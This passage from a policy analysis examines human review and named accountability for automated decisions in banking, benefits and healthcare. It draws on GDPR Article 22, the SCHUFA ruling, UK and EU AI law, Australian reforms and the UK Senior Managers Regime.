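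Similarly, *Implementation of a Quality Improvement and Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes a general practice trial in which software flagged patients with abnormal results. The estimated improvement in follow-up was 2.6 percentage points (confidence interval −2.8 to 7.9). Neither trial tested accountable routing, but both suggest that telling busy clinicians about more problems isn't enough.

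Results were more promising in hospitals that assigned the follow-up itself to a particular person or department. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms*, a systematic review, describes a radiology department that tracked abnormal mammograms, wrote to the women and arranged their next tests. The department contacted the referring doctor only if it couldn't reach the patient. Only 1% of the women went without follow-up.

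*Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines*, a review of care for small growths in the lung, includes a study of a system in which radiologists tagged suspicious scans and a coordinator made sure a specialist team reviewed them. The odds of finding lung cancer at an early stage were 24% higher with the system (confidence interval 9% to 41%). The hospitals did not randomly assign patients to the system, so other changes in care could have contributed.

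A bank or benefits agency should not expect much from an "accept" button alone. Li and colleagues mention the modest improvement of making clinicians select the action they have taken and then tracking whether it happened.

### Does routing add delay and blame?

Reviewing escalated cases takes far more time than accepting them. If the hypothetical bank escalated 5% of its 10,890 daily flags, it would have about 545 cases. Accepting them at one minute each would take nine hours of staff time, while reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 91 hours. The bank would need 15 specialists to review for six hours each with no slack, or 19 if it keeps them at 80% of capacity to avoid long waits. A bank that can't pay for them should escalate fewer cases, because a long queue would delay the customers the specialists were meant to help.

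Some people can't safely wait for a reviewer, even when the queue is well run. On a hospital ward, a nurse should be able to start the first steps of sepsis care under a standing order before a doctor accepts the alert. A benefits agency could keep paying a claimant while the case moves between staff, as HMRC now does during the month it gives people to answer its first letter. The agency loses money if the suspicion turns out to be right, so this approach suits payments that are small compared with the harm of stopping them.

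The objection about blame is harder to answer, because a name on every decision gives investigators and managers an easy target, and the specialists who take the most difficult cases will make the most visible mistakes. In the earlier example, the senior analyst gets 80% of the hard alerts right and the junior gets 90% of the routine ones right. A manager who compared those figures would think the junior was better, although the senior does better on both kinds of alert. Alves and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and suggest giving everyone some randomly selected cases and judging their performance on those.

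The decision record can also protect the specialist. If it shows that they had 40 cases waiting and three minutes for each, an inquiry has evidence against the manager who set the workload. The record protects the specialist only if the people judging them see all of it. If the deployer discloses the specialist's name but withholds the caseload, the specialist is easier to scapegoat than they would be without a record.

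The right to decline a case matters because it is unfair to hold someone answerable for work they had no power to refuse. Some people will use it to avoid difficult cases, and the system owner can check for this by comparing refusals among colleagues with similar work. It is also worth checking for too few refusals. If specialists with 40 cases waiting never decline another, they probably think refusing would count against them.

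## Legal duties for human review and named owners

Banks and agencies that send each case to an accountable person mostly do so by choice, but some laws require part of this arrangement. One kind of law requires a person to take part in individual decisions, for example by having an employee consider a loan refusal before the applicant receives it. The other kind makes a senior person accountable for the pipeline, including its threshold and staffing. A bank could comply with the first kind by having an employee review every refusal, but still have nobody accountable for the decision to give that reviewer 79 seconds per case.

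### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

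An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve automated decisions without properly reviewing them. In a 2023 case at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, Uber said its staff had reviewed its decisions to close drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, but the court found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic. Under European guidance quoted by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, human intervention should come from someone with "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", who should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds.

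The SCHUFA case concerned a decision split between two companies. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

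In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

The ruling places the duty to answer on the company that has the relevant knowledge, but the court set no threshold for relying "strongly" on a score. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off, but only as advice at a bank that also weighs the applicant's income and explanation. SCHUFA does not control how banks use its scores, so a vendor in its position needs to find out.

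### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but replaced Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

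A decision is solely automated under the Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act gives little further definition, though a minister can specify by regulation what counts. The details currently come from the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), under which a reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the discretion to change the outcome before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Employees who designed the system don't count as reviewers.

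The DWP staff who review benefit advances seem to meet most of these criteria, since they read the available information and decide before DWP pays anything. However, they don't know that a model referred the case, which prevents them from deferring to the model but also from understanding its limitations.

HMRC's staff would have found the test harder to meet when they suspended Child Benefit, because their guidance called for a suspension whenever they opened an enquiry.

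The ICO also distinguishes a system that evaluates someone from one that only applies a simple rule a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A British bank would probably struggle to argue that a filter like Bank of America's, which denied any claim that met one of three indicators, made no decision of its own. The filter was used to judge whether claims were fraudulent, and the ICO gives an automatic account freeze over suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. If the argument did succeed, firms using the crudest systems would have the fewest duties.

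The Act applies a much weaker test to the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process would apparently pass this test even if the official never took that opportunity.

### Adding a reviewer can remove rights

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that human review can be a legal duty in itself and also determines whether a decision is solely automated. Suppose a British lender's software refuses one applicant without human involvement, and an employee refuses another after reading the file for three minutes. The first applicant can demand that a person look at the case again. If the employee's reading counts as meaningful involvement, the second applicant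 has no specific right to another review, although they may still be able to complain or appeal in other ways. A lender that wants fewer challenges therefore has a reason to employ a reviewer, even one who rarely changes a decision.

The ICO found that employers often believed they had meaningful review when they did not. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO describes managers who saw scores for all applicants and had to select candidates themselves. In one example, a manager trained to review everyone reads the applications marked green but barely glances at those marked red. Although the same manager clicked the button for both groups, the ICO treats the green applicants as having had a human decision and the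 red ones an automated one.

Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is, and all of them used recruitment tools. But the pattern probably occurs elsewhere, because managers save the most time by skipping the cases the software ranks lowest, even though the people in those cases are the most likely to need a careful review.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises the ICO's view that reviewers must feel confident they won't be penalised for overriding a system. A bank that deducts 20 points from reviewers for releasing a fraudulent payment, but only one for holding an honest payment, might struggle to show that its reviewers have this confidence.

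The British rules are not yet settled. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) reports that consultation on the draft closed on 29 May and that the ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The GDPR rules apply to decisions about a person, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties for AI systems it considers high-risk. These include systems used to assess eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness, or risk and pricing in health insurance. They also include systems for triaging emergency patients and many AI medical devices.

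Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

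Neither article makes the reviewer personally liable. If a benefits agency gives a caseworker no authority to override a score, the agency has breached Article 26. If the software has no way to enter a different answer, the vendor may have breached Article 14. Dividing responsibility this way is better than blaming the caseworker, but the Act sets no minimum time per case. An agency could train its staff well and still give them 200 files a day. A regulator would then have to argue that the staff lacked "support".

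| | EU GDPR | UK GDPR | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty | The organisation taking the decision, which can include a vendor after SCHUFA | The organisation taking the decision | The vendor for design, the deployer for staffing and use |
| What a reviewer must be able to do | Assess the relevant data and change the decision | The same before it takes effect, with an understanding of the system's limits, under the ICO's draft | Interpret and reverse the output, watch for automation bias and stop the system |
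| What happens without one | Article 22 forbids the decision unless an exception applies | The decision is usually lawful with safeguards | A high-risk system breaches the Act |

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe the duties as applying since 2 August 2026, the original date for the listed uses.

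Even then, the Act will not cover some of the pipelines that have caused the most harm. Its entry on creditworthiness excludes AI for detecting financial fraud, so the hypothetical bank's filter would probably not count as high-risk. The Act's definition of AI also excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's income averaging or Tennessee's eligibility rules.

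### Australia's unfinished rules

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. In 2023 the Robodebt Royal Commission asked the government to consider one, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. The department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) describes a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the Attorney-General was still developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

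Meanwhile, the health department introduced a mandatory tool for older people seeking care at home. Assessors entered information about each person, and the tool set that person's funding level. Some people asked for a reassessment because their health had declined, and the tool gave them a lower level than before. The assessors could see the problem but could not override the tool. iTnews reports that by July the department had received 834 requests for internal review and the Ombudsman was investigating complaints.

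The Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the tool. The government has since made a narrower change that applies only when a result is "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Chaney is an independent MP, and her page promotes her own bill. That bill, introduced on 7 September, would require human override for high-risk decisions across the federal government, disclosure of where agencies use automation, and a fast right to review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) records no progress after that day, though OPAX may not have updated its entry.

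Australia's Parliament has moved faster to permit automation. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that it passed a bill on the national disability insurance scheme in August. Before the bill passed, iTnews reported that it would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including ones that would normally need a person's judgement.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies when software makes or substantially informs significant decisions, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). This disclosure might tell an older person that software helped set their funding, but the duty doesn't give their assessor the power to change the result.

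### Can people do what these laws expect?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors. The research he reviewed suggests that people are generally bad at this. They follow wrong advice, override good advice, and get little help from explanations. Green argues that the policies therefore make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can defend a dubious algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, then blame that person when the check fails.

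Allegheny County's child protection workers followed the risk score less often when it was wrong, so the claim that human reviewers cannot catch mistakes is too strong if it covers every kind of review. But these workers had other information to compare with the score, which a law that only requires a reviewer does not guarantee. The AI Act also requires reviewers to have competence and authority, but it does not expressly require deployers to test whether their reviewers catch mistakes.

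The cases support Green's point about legitimacy. HMRC and UnitedHealth both stress that people made the final decisions, but that doesn't address complaints about what those people could see or which cases reached them.

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public could then review the justification. This process would have exposed the lack of evidence behind many review queues. But the board that approved HMRC's programme did not know about the moved payroll check, so approval would need to lapse whenever an agency makes a change like that.

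*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) makes a related criticism without taking a position on whether people or algorithms should decide. It warns of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker sees a weakness in an algorithm, adds a person to compensate, and expects to get the strengths of both, but the combination can create new problems. Crootof, Kaminski and Price's agreement about the regulation is more persuasive because their views of the technology range from optimistic to skeptical.

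"Humans in the Loop" identifies nine roles a person might serve and argues that a law should specify which one the person is meant to fill. A person correcting errors needs evidence besides the score and enough time to use it. A person providing "friction" only has to slow the process down, so a busy schedule might help. A person in an "accountability" role must be able to answer for the result, which is unfair if they had no power over it. A fraud analyst with 79 seconds to review a case might create some friction but would struggle in the other two roles.

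Crootof and colleagues also point out that laws can encourage organisations to add people for the wrong reasons, such as to shield a decision from challenge or to get lighter regulation. The lender that hires a reviewer to avoid demands for a second review would be an example. The American exemption for clinical software that lets a professional review the basis for its recommendations creates a similar incentive.

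### Why keep a person anyway?

One reply to Green is that human review can matter even if it doesn't improve accuracy. People may feel disrespected if nobody considers their situation before a decision is made about their home or medical care. This is a good reason to let claimants speak to someone who can decide their case, but a poor defence of most review queues, because claimants never meet the reviewer and often don't know there is one.

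Another reply is that a claimant who says "that isn't my bank account" needs someone who can listen, check and reverse the decision. But that person can get involved after the claimant contests the decision, so the right to contest doesn't justify a human check on every case. The right also helps only the people who use it, and most Americans who were refused skilled nursing never appealed.

The need to correct unusual cases is a more convincing reason to review decisions before they take effect. The Australian tool's designers could not anticipate every combination of illnesses and living conditions, and an assessor in the person's home could notice when the result made no sense. Assessors will also make bad overrides, as Green could point out, but removing the override prevents good corrections too and leaves the person with a formal review that can take much longer.

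These replies support different arrangements depending on the decision. A quick appeal to a person may be enough for small, reversible decisions, but a decision that stops someone's rent money or care needs a capable reviewer before it takes effect. The reviewer in either case cannot be accountable for a threshold that sends thousands of honest people into the queue.

### Senior Responsible Owners in government

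British government departments appoint a Senior Responsible Owner to answer for a programme as a whole. For the largest projects, a published appointment letter sets out the owner's objectives and the limits of their authority. Since 2014, these owners have also had to explain their delivery decisions to parliamentary committees themselves, while ministers still answer for the policy.

The arrangement suits a programme with a budget and an end date. A decision pipeline can run for years after the project that built it has closed, while staff change its data, threshold and letters, so it needs an owner for as long as it runs. DWP's public records list an owner for each model, but HMRC's travel-data checks had none, even though the role was well established in government.

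No specific legal penalty applies to an owner who does the job badly. They might lose the role, receive a poor appraisal or face difficult questions from MPs. These consequences can matter to a senior official's career, but they depend on someone in the department or Parliament deciding to pursue the problem.

### Senior managers in finance

The Senior Managers Regime for British banks began in 2016 and later expanded to most financial firms. A parliamentary commission had found in 2013 that senior bankers escaped responsibility for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, and the regime was meant to remove those excuses.

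| | Senior Responsible Owner | Senior manager |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By the department | By the firm, usually after approval from a regulator |
| Scope | A programme and its intended results | Areas of the business listed in a statement of responsibilities |
| Test after a failure | Judgement of the department, auditors or MPs | Whether the manager took reasonable steps to prevent the firm's breach |
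| Possible sanctions | Removal from the role, ordinary employment measures, public criticism | Unlimited fines, public censure, a ban from senior roles |

A bank must also keep a map of who is responsible for what, so that no important area lacks an owner. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area, but it has to prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

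For the manager who owns the hypothetical bank's fraud filter, the evidence might include tests of the filter, monthly figures on legitimate payments it held, and a note explaining the choice of threshold. Chaturvedi and colleagues call choosing a threshold an accountability decision in its own right and want the justification recorded. A request for more analysts, with the board's reply, would also help. A manager who had never asked how many flags were false would have a weaker case.

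The regime covers only breaches of financial rules, and holding an honest payment may not break any. The regime also gives a tenant no right to phone the manager about a £900 payment. The manager answers to the regulator for the bank's controls, so the tenant still needs a case owner.

Other regulators are considering named owners too. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO suggested in October 2026 that organisations register each AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. So far, this is only a suggestion in a call for evidence.

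### Does personal accountability change behaviour?

The case closest to a decision pipeline is that of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. Many could not use their accounts properly, and the bank did not return to normal until December. A company owned by TSB's parent built and ran the platform. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the outsourcing properly, including getting enough assurance that the vendor was ready.

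The bank's fine was about 600 times larger than Abarca's, but his may have made more of an impression on other technology chiefs. His fine established that a senior manager can't rely on a vendor's word alone. But such fines have been rare, so most managers have little reason to expect one.

The evidence on behaviour is weaker than the regime's prominence suggests. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to give their regulator that answer, and the survey had no comparison group. The evidence that liability changes what whole firms do is somewhat better. For example, payment scams fell after British firms had to refund most victims.

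Enforcement of the rules on individual decisions is also patchy, though some penalties are large. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. A fine that size gives other companies a reason to examine how they dismiss workers or close accounts. They might give reviewers more time, or only keep better records of reviews that are just as quick.

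### An owner without power

The most serious objection to named owners is that they can become another layer of people to blame. Suppose the hypothetical bank appoints a head of fraud systems and makes her answerable for wrongly held payments. She finds that analysts need six minutes for a proper review but currently spend 79 seconds. At the current threshold, proper reviews would take about 180 analysts, and the bank has 40. With 40, she would have to raise the threshold until the filter flagged no more than 2,400 payments a day, and accept that the bank would miss more fraud.

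If the finance director controls the budget and the risk committee controls the threshold, the named owner can change neither. An inquiry that looked only at the organisation chart would still hold her responsible for a choice other people made.

The reasonable-steps test gives her some protection, because a regulator must consider what someone in her position could have done. That protection is strongest if she can show that she asked for more staff or a higher threshold, and can show who refused. The bank could protect her further by giving her the power to pause the filter, or at least to stop it from freezing accounts while the board considers her request. If the board orders her to restart it with 40 analysts and the same threshold, the directors should sign that decision themselves.
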